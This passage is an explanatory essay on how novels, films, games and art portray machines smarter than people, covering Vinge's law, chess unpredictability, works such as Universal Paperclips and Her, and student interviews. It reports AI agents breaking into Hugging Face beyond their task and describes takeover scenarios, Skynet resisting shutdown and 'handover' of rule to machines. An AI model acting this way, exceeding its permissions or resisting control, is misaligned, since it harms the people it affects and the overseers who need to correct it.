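# How fiction, film and art shape public understanding of living with machines more intelligent than people

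## What does it mean to live alongside superior machine intelligence?

Novels, films and art about intelligent machines give many people their first picture of life with minds more capable than their own, and often their only one. No society in history has lived with something better than its best members at science, persuasion, planning and war all at once. Every child grows up among people who know more, and most adults have met someone cleverer, but the gap between two humans is small, and both have a similar body, a similar lifespan and a need for sleep. A voter, journalist or minister who tries to think about life with superior machines has little to go on except forecasts and stories, and the stories are much better known.

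### What the words mean

Superintelligence usually means a machine mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field of thought. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they aren't superintelligent, because they can do nothing else. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the three levels that people in the industry commonly use: artificial narrow intelligence for systems that do a single task, artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems that match people, and superintelligence for systems that surpass them. A chatbot of 2026 doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels, because it does thousands of different tasks, some far better than a person and some worse.

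In the United States, "Super Intelligence" now also has an official meaning, which doesn't require a machine to be more intelligent than people. In an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Donald Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the full text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers whatever federal law already called artificial intelligence, which means any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. A film-recommendation service would meet that definition, and a spam filter probably would too.

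MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the White House said it chose "Super Intelligence" because the name conveys what the technology can really do. The Hindustan Times attributed the change to AI's poor public image. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress. California's governor instead told state agencies to keep the old term, and in December Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on federal websites. She also noted that spelling can help distinguish Trump's term, which is two capitalized words, from the industry's "superintelligence", which is typically one.

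Coexistence means any lasting arrangement in which people and superintelligent machines both continue to exist, whoever holds power. It includes a world in which people give the orders and one in which a machine rules and people live as its comfortable dependants. Some AI developers take the second possibility seriously. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a developer at a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent machine to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than the one he feared most, in which everyone dies. This evidence is limited, because it comes from one unnamed developer and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote it, but she adds that many people there regard such a handover as one of the better outcomes.

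Critics have named the attitude "handoverism". In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi cites two prominent researchers, Jan Leike and Boaz Barak, who reject it and want people to stay in control. The blogger is gloomier, concluding that every alternative plan so far looks at least as bad, except not building superintelligent machines at all.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction gets most of the attention. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But people could also survive in good health and permanently lose any say in their future, which would be both coexistence and an existential catastrophe. Whether living under the developer's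 kindly ruler would be such a catastrophe depends on how much self-government is worth, which no engineering result will settle.

An AI narrative is any story, invented or factual, that portrays intelligent machines. *The Terminator* is one, and so is a newspaper report about a mathematician and his chatbot. Grouping them makes sense because people don't keep them apart. For example, in NPR's 2026 broadcast *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, Scott Detrow told his colleague, the host Elissa Nadworny, that his interview with an AI whistleblower who warned that a rogue system could dominate humanity had made him think of *The Matrix*.

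Detrow is also a good example of how a person can picture an event clearly without thinking it likely. He told Nadworny that the nuclear blast in *Terminator 2* had always frightened him and that he kept going back to it, but he also said that he doesn't think AI is anywhere close to seizing the missile silos.

People can mistake how hard a future is to imagine for how unlikely it is. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a machine a thousand times more capable than people, as TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reported. Literally, this describes what Wang finds hard to imagine, though he presumably meant it as a forecast. The forecast may be sound, but the difficulty of picturing an outcome is weak evidence against that outcome. This evidence is also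 biased toward pessimism if, as the researchers Vicsek and Pinter concluded from interviews, people find bad AI futures easier to picture than good ones.

### From Homer to Skynet

Stories about manufactured minds are far older than computers. In Book 18 of the *Iliad*, a Greek epic from around the eighth century BC, the lame smith-god Hephaestus leans on attendants he has made from gold. They look like living girls and have understanding, speech and strength. They help him across his workshop, and nobody in the poem wonders whether they might want to do anything else. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is largely about that question. Victor Frankenstein's creature is made by a man, though it is not a machine, and it has wants of its own. Victor abandons it. It learns language by spying on a family, and it is stronger and hardier than people. It asks Victor to make it a companion. He begins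 one but destroys it, and the creature takes revenge on the people he loves.

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has destroyed most of its machinery because a scholar persuaded the inhabitants that machines were evolving faster than people and would become their masters. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in Prague in 1920, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Its robots are artificial workers made of something like flesh, and a factory sells them by the thousand. They take over the world's work, then its soldiering, and finally they revolt and leave one human alive. The factory's director credits them with enormous intelligence, but they defeat people with numbers and weapons. Machines that win by thinking better came a little later, in Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where they manage the world economy so well that people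 have stopped steering it, mostly without noticing.

The term "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Writers could now extrapolate from a real research field, and over the following decades AI fiction grew from a small part of science fiction into a regular subject of popular cinema. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL, kills most of the crew. Machines also turn on people in *The Terminator* (1984), *The Matrix* (1999) and *Ex Machina* (2014). The NPR journalists named these films in 2026, but Nadworny had asked for films with killer AI, so their list doesn't represent the genre. Hopeful works exist too, such as the Culture novels that Iain M. Banks began in 1987, but the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, has reported that popular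 portrayals tend to feature human-shaped machines and extreme outcomes.

### Intelligence is not consciousness

Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals in varied circumstances. Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. One can exist without the other. For example, a dog almost certainly feels pain, though it will never prove a theorem. Nobody has shown that theorem-proving software feels anything.

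Films tend to merge intelligence and consciousness, partly because audiences find it hard to care about a character with no inner life. In *Terminator 2*, the danger begins when the military computer network Skynet becomes "self-aware" at 2:14 one August morning. Its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and it fights back. Similarly, in Čapek's earlier play *R.U.R.*, the robots are useful and docile until a scientist at the factory alters some of them so that they can feel, and the revolt comes after that.

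A viewer who took this as a lesson would watch for signs of awareness, which are the wrong signs. A system needs a goal and enough ability to do damage, and neither requires it to be aware. Geoff Brumfiel, NPR's science correspondent, described a case from the same summer, in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from a group of about 1,200 coordinated to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to break in; they did it to carry out their task. Investigators could read the agents' messages and assess the damage without first deciding whether the agents were aware.

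Consciousness still matters to coexistence because people may owe something to a machine that can suffer, however intelligent it is. When a story treats "is it conscious?" and "is it dangerous?" as a single question, both become harder to answer.

### Why the question is now practical

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had worked with the company's AI model, Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a note in which he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library,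 Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, and a machine-written draft for human readers came to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians therefore have a result that they can rely on but that none of them yet fully understands, and their confidence rests largely on other software. Governments have also begun to set up offices that use the term superintelligence. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes one that the US Justice Department announced on 5 November to coordinate its enforcement work.

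None of this amounts to superintelligence in the technical sense. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the lines of attack over about six weeks of joint work. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well because software can check the answers instantly and without error, which it can't do for a peace treaty or a school reform. A task force with "Super Intelligence" in its name deals with software that already exists, but a citizen who knows the word from films could easily mistake the name for official confirmation that superintelligent machines have arrived.

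Experts disagree on whether and when superintelligence will arrive. Wang wrote that it "is arriving" and that the remaining gaps are practical know-how, plumbing and experimentation rather than intelligence. Teslo heard people in San Francisco predict that AI systems would start improving themselves without human help within months, a step many of them expect to lead to superintelligence. Other researchers think today's methods will stall well short of superintelligence, or that it is decades away.

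The Riemann proof is some evidence against slower forecasts of AI progress. The Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had until recently expected the problem to stand until 2035, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested only a month earlier that humans and AI together might solve it by 2050. But one problem solved early, in the field best suited to machines, doesn't show that every early forecast is right. Whether and when superintelligence arrives also depends partly on what people decide. Wang himself called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable, and Senator Bernie Sanders has asked Congress to ban it.

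People have to form a view about living with machines more intelligent than they are, although nobody has lived that way and nobody can say when it will happen. Most of the stories they can draw on are older than the machines. This raises three questions. Why is such a life so hard to imagine? What do novels, films and other works of culture add to the attempt? What are the risks when citizens or officials rely on them?

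## How can anyone portray a mind greater than their own?

Early in his career, the American writer Vernor Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!" in the March 1966 issue of the magazine *Analog*. Its hero, according to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee whom surgeons have given human-level intelligence. Vinge then wanted to write a sequel about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He could write Norman because Norman was roughly as intelligent as he was, but the human in the sequel would have been more intelligent than Vinge. He never wrote that sequel, but he once tried something similar, and the editor John W. Campbell rejected it. Campbell's letter said, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," according to Vinge's own account, which is quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong.

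Vinge concluded that writers should keep a superhuman character offstage, or show it as a child or in disguise. He later designed the galaxy in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) to deal with the problem. Its laws of nature limit how intelligent anything can be near the centre, so characters of ordinary intelligence can have adventures there while the incomprehensible minds stay further out.

*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) describes the same trouble spreading through Vinge's profession. "Hard" science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology will do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". If they extrapolated honestly, they arrived at machines more intelligent than people, and they had no basis for extrapolating further. Earlier writers could place such beings millions of years in the future, but by 1993 Vinge thought that even a story about an empire spanning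 a few planets was set too late to avoid them. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### Vinge's law

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a rule from Campbell's rejection and called it Vinge's law: characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. To know how such a character would think, the author would have to be that smart too.

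The word "significantly" matters because Yudkowsky admits that authors can cheat a little. A crime writer can spend a month on a puzzle that her detective solves in minutes. She can plant the decisive clue, choose only puzzles she knows how to solve, and make a plan succeed even if it only sounds good. She can also borrow intelligence from someone else. The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov advised on *The Queen's Gambit* (2020), a television series about a chess prodigy, but no superintelligence is available to advise on a script about one.

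James Wallace Harris, writing on the blog Classics of Science Fiction in 2025, calls Campbell's verdict silly, since Campbell had been publishing stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. Harris lists authors who did write superior humans. In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation turns Charlie Gordon, a janitor with a learning disability, into a genius who picks up languages and outdoes academics. In Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, genetic engineers produce people who need less sleep and use the extra hours to get ahead.

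Those characters are believable because, as Harris explains, Charlie reaches the top of the existing human range and Kress's sleepless people simply have longer days. But Vinge's law doesn't rule out characters like these. Harris finds the transformed humans in Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* and *2001* almost impossible to imagine. The comparison with space travel doesn't support his case either, because a writer in 1940 could understand a rocket without having flown in one.

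### Why a better mind is unpredictable

A short argument supports the rule. *Vingean uncertainty* makes it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997.

No one can predict every choice of a better mind, because anyone who could would be able to choose as well as it does. If a chess spectator could name in advance the move Deep Blue would choose in any position, she could play those moves in her own games and play exactly as well as Deep Blue. Since Deep Blue is the better player, at least some of its moves will surprise her. The same reasoning applies to anything that requires choices, such as negotiation or military planning.

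The conclusion doesn't apply to every move. Many are obvious, and any club player can foresee that Deep Blue will recapture when its queen is taken. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, an attentive child already knows the best move, so a superintelligence couldn't find a better one.

A reader commenting on the Arbital page objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second. A person working through one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

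Unlike a chess player with a clock running, a novelist has time to work out some of what a greater mind might do. Vinge distinguished minds that are better than ours from minds that are only faster, which he called "weak superhumanity". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that would set them free. An author can write such a prisoner reasonably well, because she can spend a year on a plan that the prisoner forms while the captors get through about half a minute of thought.

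Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean a better kind of mind, which extra thinking time can't produce. He doubted that a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would reach a single human insight even after a thousand years' worth of thought. He suspected that many speculations about superintelligence describe only faster minds, and the same is probably true of most fictional machines, which hack, calculate and plan as a gifted person would, but without pausing.

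The argument also falls short of proving Vinge's law. It shows that an author can't reliably work out what a superior mind would do, but it doesn't show that readers would notice the mistakes. Readers aren't superintelligent either, so a scheme that looks brilliant to the author may look brilliant to them. The law therefore probably goes too far if "convincing" only means that an audience believes in the character. The argument does support warning audiences that a superintelligent character can be entirely convincing and still make bad choices throughout the story.

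### What chess leaves predictable

A spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's next move still knows that it will play to win and that it will probably beat an amateur.

Chess players can put a number on the bet. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results, and the gap between two ratings predicts how a match will go. If *d* is the stronger player's advantage in rating points, then

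expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Between equals, *d* is 0, and the expected score is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−400/400) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games the stronger player would collect about 99 points, for instance through 98 wins and two draws.

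The best chess program is already rated nearly 800 points above the best human. TechSpot put the program Stockfish at around 3653 in 2026, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player in history. The Elo formula gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.988. That figure is rough, because Elo ratings are only strictly comparable among players who compete with one another, and programs mostly play programs. But *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* notes that by 2016 almost a decade had passed since any human had won a game against a top program.

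The game's governing body treats some results as certain. FIDE (2023) uses a table instead of the formula, based on a slightly different curve. In the table's terms, as ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* explains, a grandmaster rated 2650 has an expected score of exactly 100 percent against a player rated 1900, and so gains no rating points by winning. (The formula would give 98.7 percent.)

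Expecting Deep Blue to win a chess game doesn't make its moves any easier to predict. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. A spectator first estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each of them 5 percent. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using her percentages. Her forecast for any single turn is the same for both programs, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

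If Deep Blue makes a move she thought absurd, she should suspect that it has found something good, but if RandomBlue makes such a move, she can expect to beat it sooner.

A writer can't work out the winning moves of a machine smarter than she is, but if she knows what it is trying to achieve, she can say how the game will end. Writers can therefore foresee more than Vinge suggested when he described an opaque wall across the future.

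How well people can predict a smarter mind depends on the setting. Chess has a fixed board and a known goal. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice who can't imagine what a chess program will do to her pieces can still be sure that it won't knock over the board. A machine acting in the wider world would have no such boundary, and people might not know its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* suggests that they could still learn something about it. Suppose people found an enormous alien machine whose hard metal pipes kept their shape and whose superconducting cables carried power efficiently. They could infer that a capable designer had made it for some purpose, even if they never learned what the purpose was.

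### A different mind, and not only a bigger one

An author who has decided what a machine achieves must still decide what it is like. The easiest choice is to make it an exaggerated version of a person. This is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human form, feelings or motives to something that isn't human. It produces computers that resent their makers or gloat over a defeated hero, and films usually add a human body, if only because an actor plays the part.

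In 1984 the British philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed thinking about "the space of possible minds", which makes the mistake easier to see. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) explains that this space includes every mind that evolution has produced on Earth, the minds of any extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but never did, and all the artificial minds that people might build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a piece of software and so argues that the number of possible minds is infinite. That premise is debatable, but Sloman's idea requires only that minds can differ in more ways than human minds do.

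Human minds would then be a small cluster in a very large space, and the features they share needn't occur together in other minds. Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, imagines a machine that is clearly aware of its surroundings but feels no emotion and can't suffer. Readers find such combinations hard to imagine because they have never met one. If they read that a brilliant character has spent years alone in a laboratory, they will assume, without being told, that the character is lonely.

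The science writer Philip Ball therefore wants to stop using the human mind as the standard for all others. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (Ball, 2026), he includes plants and bacteria among the things that might have minds, and he warns that keeping the human standard increases the risk of anthropomorphizing AI.

Sloman's phrase is a metaphor, though. Nobody has mapped the space, so an author can't use it to work out where a future machine would fall. Even today's chatbots are hard to place in that space. They have learned from an immense quantity of human writing and talk much as people do, but they are built nothing like a brain. An author might be badly wrong to give such a machine ordinary human motives, or to assume that it had nothing human about it.

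### Is intelligence a single scale?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks that talk of greater minds wrongly treats intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius near the loud end and machines about to become deafening. He asks how anyone would rank an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla. Science has no such ranking, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do.

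Kelly considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. He expects machines to think differently from people and recommends thinking of them as artificial aliens. He accepts that they will exceed people in many dimensions of thought but denies that any one of them will do everything better. He notes that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

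*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated April Fools' Day, reads as a parody of this style of argument. It gives seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. The parody weakens part of Kelly's case. Size also has several dimensions, including height, weight and volume, yet a cargo ship is clearly larger than a sailor. Kelly could fairly reply that a ship exceeds a sailor on all of those measures at once, and that he doubts a machine will do the same across the many kinds of thinking.

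Kelly based his doubt on an engineer's rule that a general-purpose device can't outperform specialized ones. The rule was easier to believe in 2017, before a single chatbot could draft letters, write software and work through mathematics problems. But chatbots' abilities are still uneven, as he would predict, so the evidence doesn't refute him.

Most of the argument about unpredictability holds even if Kelly is right about everything else. The chess example involves one ability, but the same reasoning applies to any other. If a machine were better than every human at persuasion and hopeless at everything else, no scriptwriter could compose its best speech, and it would still matter a great deal to anyone who had to fight an election against it. Kelly also denies a stronger claim than the definition of superintelligence makes. The definition requires a machine to be far better than humans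 in nearly every field, so people could still be better in a few.

If intelligence has many dimensions, an author has to say what her machine is better at. Many stories instead treat intelligence as a single quantity, and a machine with enough of it can break any code, charm any guard and foresee whatever the hero will do. But a machine that is superb at breaking codes may not understand people well enough to charm a guard.

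Kelly also attacks what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody will discover how cells age just by reading published research, because someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living cells take time. Chess has another kind of limit. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that chess is a draw when both sides play well enough, so no player, however intelligent, will get much beyond a rating of 4000. The figure is his own estimate, and nobody has proved that chess is a draw. Still, in some situations the best available move isn't very good, and a mind that can find it gains nothing more from being cleverer. Stories in which a machine cures every disease overnight usually leave out these limits.

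### How artists get round the problem

Artists can still suggest a mind whose thinking they can't imagine. Most of the good solutions resemble Campbell's advice in that they keep the mind itself out of sight and give the audience its words, its effects or its absence.

#### A machine that lectures and falls silent

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem took the most direct approach and let the machine talk. His *Golem XIV*, which appeared in full in 1981, is presented as a collection of documents about an American military supercomputer. Its builders want a master strategist, but the machine has no interest in military supremacy and ends up giving lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, it tells its human audience that evolution does not work for their benefit. It argues that organisms exist to pass on the genetic code, and that the code has become worse at building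 them over time. By its account, an alga, which lives on sunlight, is better engineered than an eagle. In a later lecture, it talks about itself and about higher levels of mind separated by zones that no message can cross. Then it stops speaking. In an afterword, one of the scientists considers what the silence might mean but does not find out.

Lem ingeniously excuses the limits of his own mind by having Golem talk down to its listeners. He only has to write what a superior intelligence would tell people, which is much easier than writing what it would tell an equal. Few works do as much to discourage anthropomorphism as *Golem XIV*, which includes instructions warning visitors that Golem has no personality in any sense they would recognize, even when it behaves as if it did.

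The lectures are original and sometimes dazzling, but Lem wrote them, so they are still ideas that a very clever human could have. A reader learns what it's like to be lectured by a greater mind but learns very little about sharing a world with one, because Golem wants almost nothing from people and leaves them much as they were.

#### A partner who outgrows people offstage

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Theodore, a lonely man who writes personal letters for other people, falls in love with his computer's new operating system, Samantha, voiced by Scarlett Johansson. For most of the film Samantha is a quick, funny and slightly insecure woman without a body. Then she begins to change, mostly when Theodore isn't listening. She and other operating systems have built a new version of the dead philosopher Alan Watts. Soon after introducing him to Theodore, she excuses herself so that she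 and Watts can continue without words.

Eventually Theodore asks Samantha whether she talks to anyone else while she is talking to him. She does, to 8,316 others, and she is in love with 641 of them. Jonze doesn't have to write any of those conversations, because the audience can see from the numbers alone that Theodore has misunderstood what he was living with. The numbers also fit Kelly's view rather well, because Samantha has gained an ability no human has, more than she has moved up a scale. Vinge predicted in 1993 that superhuman minds would communicate at rates far beyond speech, and *Her* shows how sad this is for Theodore, who can only talk.

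When Samantha leaves with all the other operating systems in Spike Jonze's *Her*, she compares her life with Theodore to a book that she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words are almost infinite. The image works well in place of an explanation that Jonze couldn't have written. He doesn't reveal where the machines have gone or what they want there.

*Her* avoids a conflict between people and its operating systems by never showing where the systems go when they leave. They don't seem to need the electricity, land or computers that people use, so they can far surpass humans while hurting only the people who loved them. Samantha's longing and guilt also remain recognizably human to the end. The film is a moving account of being left behind by a superior mind, but it gives viewers little idea of what would happen if that mind stayed.

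#### A player who becomes the machine

*Universal Paperclips* (2017), a browser game by the designer Frank Lantz, puts the player in the machine's position. Lantz took the idea from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The game opens with text, numbers and a button that makes one paperclip. The player sells clips, adjusts their price and buys equipment that makes more automatically. The machine can cure cancer and then male baldness to win more trust from its human owners, which brings it more computing power. After it releases a fleet of hypnotic drones, the screen stops showing customers and money and instead shows the amount of available matter, about six octillion grams, the mass of the Earth.

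The game never announces that humanity has died. Players who work out that the six octillion grams of matter must include everybody have usually already started turning it into clips. After using up the Earth, the machine converts the rest of the universe, and it makes the last clips from its own equipment.

This game conveys better than any other work discussed here how a machine could do terrible harm without hatred, or any feeling at all. The player supplies the motive, an ordinary wish to see a number go up. For several hours a reasonable person shares the machine's goal, and each step seems sensible given the one before.

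But the player doesn't become more intelligent. When the machine needs a brilliant invention, the player buys it by clicking on its name, and it works. This is the author's cheat of decreeing that a plan will succeed, and Lantz uses it dozens of times. The game also fixes the goal in advance. Researchers disagree about whether a real superintelligence would pursue a single goal so stubbornly, but someone who has spent an evening doing so in the game may find the idea more plausible than the evidence warrants.

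#### Screenwriters who argue about it

Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024), which won a contest for works about superintelligence, builds its plot around Campbell's problem. The writers of a television series learn that the new season's villain will be an artificial superintelligence. Since a villain needs a motive and a weakness, they ask why it would want to hurt anyone and why nobody can switch it off. A newcomer who knows about machine learning keeps explaining why the answers they like wouldn't work.

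The film lasts under half an hour and consists almost entirely of people talking in a room. That suits the subject surprisingly well, because the writers raise the objections that most viewers would, and viewers hear each objection before the reply. The film also treats anthropomorphism candidly, showing professionals who try to give the machine a human personality because that makes drama easier.

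The drawback is that the superintelligence never appears. Viewers get an argument about such a mind but no experience of one, and they have to take the newcomer's word for much of it. Because the scriptwriter decides which debates a fictional expert wins, someone who finds the film persuasive still has to check whether actual experts agree, and they disagree with several of its points.

#### An exhibition of the aftermath

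The Misalignment Museum, which opened in San Francisco in 2023, leaves out the machine's reasoning and its victory. Its curator, Audrey Kim, asked visitors to imagine that an artificial general intelligence has wiped out most of humanity, realized that this was wrong and set up a memorial to apologize. Researchers use "misalignment" to mean that a machine's goals differ from what people intended. One exhibit, *Paperclip Embrace*, shows two human busts holding each other, made of about 15,000 paperclips.

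This approach can work because, as in chess against a much stronger player, people can imagine the final position even if they can't imagine the moves that lead to it. An artist can put that final position in a room, where visitors can walk around a loss that forecasters express only as a percentage. Visitors don't have to follow a plot or accept a particular theory of how the disaster happened, and the jokes make it possible to stay for a while.

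The imaginary alien machine's pipes and cables were evidence about its designer because the designer had made them. The museum can't offer that kind of evidence about a greater mind, since human artists made everything in it. It can only show what they feel about such a mind. Its premise is also the most human one in any of these works, because a machine that regrets what it has done and hopes for forgiveness has a conscience much like ours. If engineers knew how to build a machine with that kind of conscience, it presumably wouldn't have killed most of humanity in the museum's story.

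## Why is a shared future with such machines hard to picture?

Most attempts to imagine daily life with a machine more intelligent than people describe either a war or present-day life with slightly better appliances. They leave open who would go to work, what children would learn at school, and who would hear the complaint when the machine turned down a planning application. This is surprising because these questions are about people, whom novelists and citizens know well, and answering them might not require following the machine's thinking.

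### What sixty students could imagine

The most direct evidence comes from interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, which Vicsek and Pinter (2026) report in *Envisioning AI futures*. They wanted people without expert knowledge, so they excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone working in IT. Half of the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and half between October 2024 and February 2025.

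The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good long-term future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student thought would really happen.

The students easily imagined bad futures. One described everything in flames, people running away and a civil war between humans and robots, then added that this was probably from some film whose title he didn't know. About a third of the students named a well-known title instead of giving a description. When an interviewer asked one of them for a distant negative future, she said, "Like the Matrix!"

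Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, and seven of those eight mentioned it anyway. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," another student said.

Students described good futures in much less detail. They hoped for better healthcare, more security and machines that would take over dangerous jobs, but most said little more than that. Those who gave details often described housework, such as a home that obeys spoken commands or a robot that washes the dishes. An easier life was by far the most common theme. Vicsek and Pinter found only a few explicit references to hopeful science fiction: *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. The last two are weak examples of a good shared future, since in *Elysium* the rich keep their miraculous medical machines on a space station, out of everyone else's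 reach, and *Her* ends with the machines leaving.

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap, and they think it comes from the stories available in the culture. A famous film provides a plot, a turning point and a set of roles, so students can describe a disaster by remembering one, but they have to invent a good society during the interview.

Few students expected the disasters they described, even though these were the futures they could picture best. Of the 60 students, two considered science fiction highly realistic, six considered it entirely unrealistic, and most thought it exaggerated something true. Students typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. They found mildly pleasant futures, with robots helping around the house, much more achievable.

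At about the same time, AI researchers were giving much earlier dates for very capable machines. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a survey from December 2024 in which researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, when the students will be around 40. The comparison is loose because the students gave dates for a catastrophe and the researchers for a capability. The researchers' date also moved to 2098 when they were asked about automating every occupation, and only about a tenth of those invited replied.

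### What changed after ChatGPT

Many of the students in the earlier interviews had no direct experience of advanced AI. Several had used only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI, so the students' ideas often came mainly from films. By 2024–25 many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Earlier students had often assumed that machines wouldn't produce real art any time soon. That assumption had largely disappeared, and some students now worried that machines were already producing it.

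After using a chatbot, some students thought its fluency made the films more plausible, while others thought it showed how much the films exaggerate. Using it also gave them new material for imagining good futures, but they mostly imagined more of the help it already gave. This is understandable, because people learn very little from having a program tidy up an essay about what it would be like to live with a machine that can outthink a government.

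Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that sixty students without technical training, all in one capital city, can't show how common the imagination gap is in Hungary, let alone elsewhere. They also interviewed different students in each period, so they can't show that anyone's mind changed or that ChatGPT caused the differences. The interviews can't establish that films cause the gap either, because a student who mentions *The Terminator* may only be illustrating a fear she would have had anyway. Experiments that measure opinions after a film are better suited to testing whether films have this effect.

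Opinion may also have changed since the last interview. *Egy friss felmérés szerint a magyarok valós veszélynek tartják, hogy az AI* (Molnár, October 2026) reports on a survey in which Hungarians regarded extermination by AI as a real danger and most would support halting its development. People who thought the danger was two centuries away would probably be less keen to halt development now.

### Psychological barriers

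Psychological distance is how remote something feels from a person's present life. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argued that people think about remote things more abstractly. For example, someone moving house thinks about a fresh start a year before the move and about boxes the day before. Vicsek and Pinter draw on their work to argue that a threat that seems distant gives people less reason to act today. A student who placed the robot uprising in the 2200s could take it fairly seriously and still do nothing about it.

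However, the remote disasters the students imagined were more vivid than the nearby comforts, the opposite of what Trope and Liberman's argument suggests. This is probably because films supply the kind of detail that distance usually removes.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) add three more barriers in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a preprint on why warnings of extinction hadn't produced a mass movement. The preprint comes largely from the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger rules for AI.

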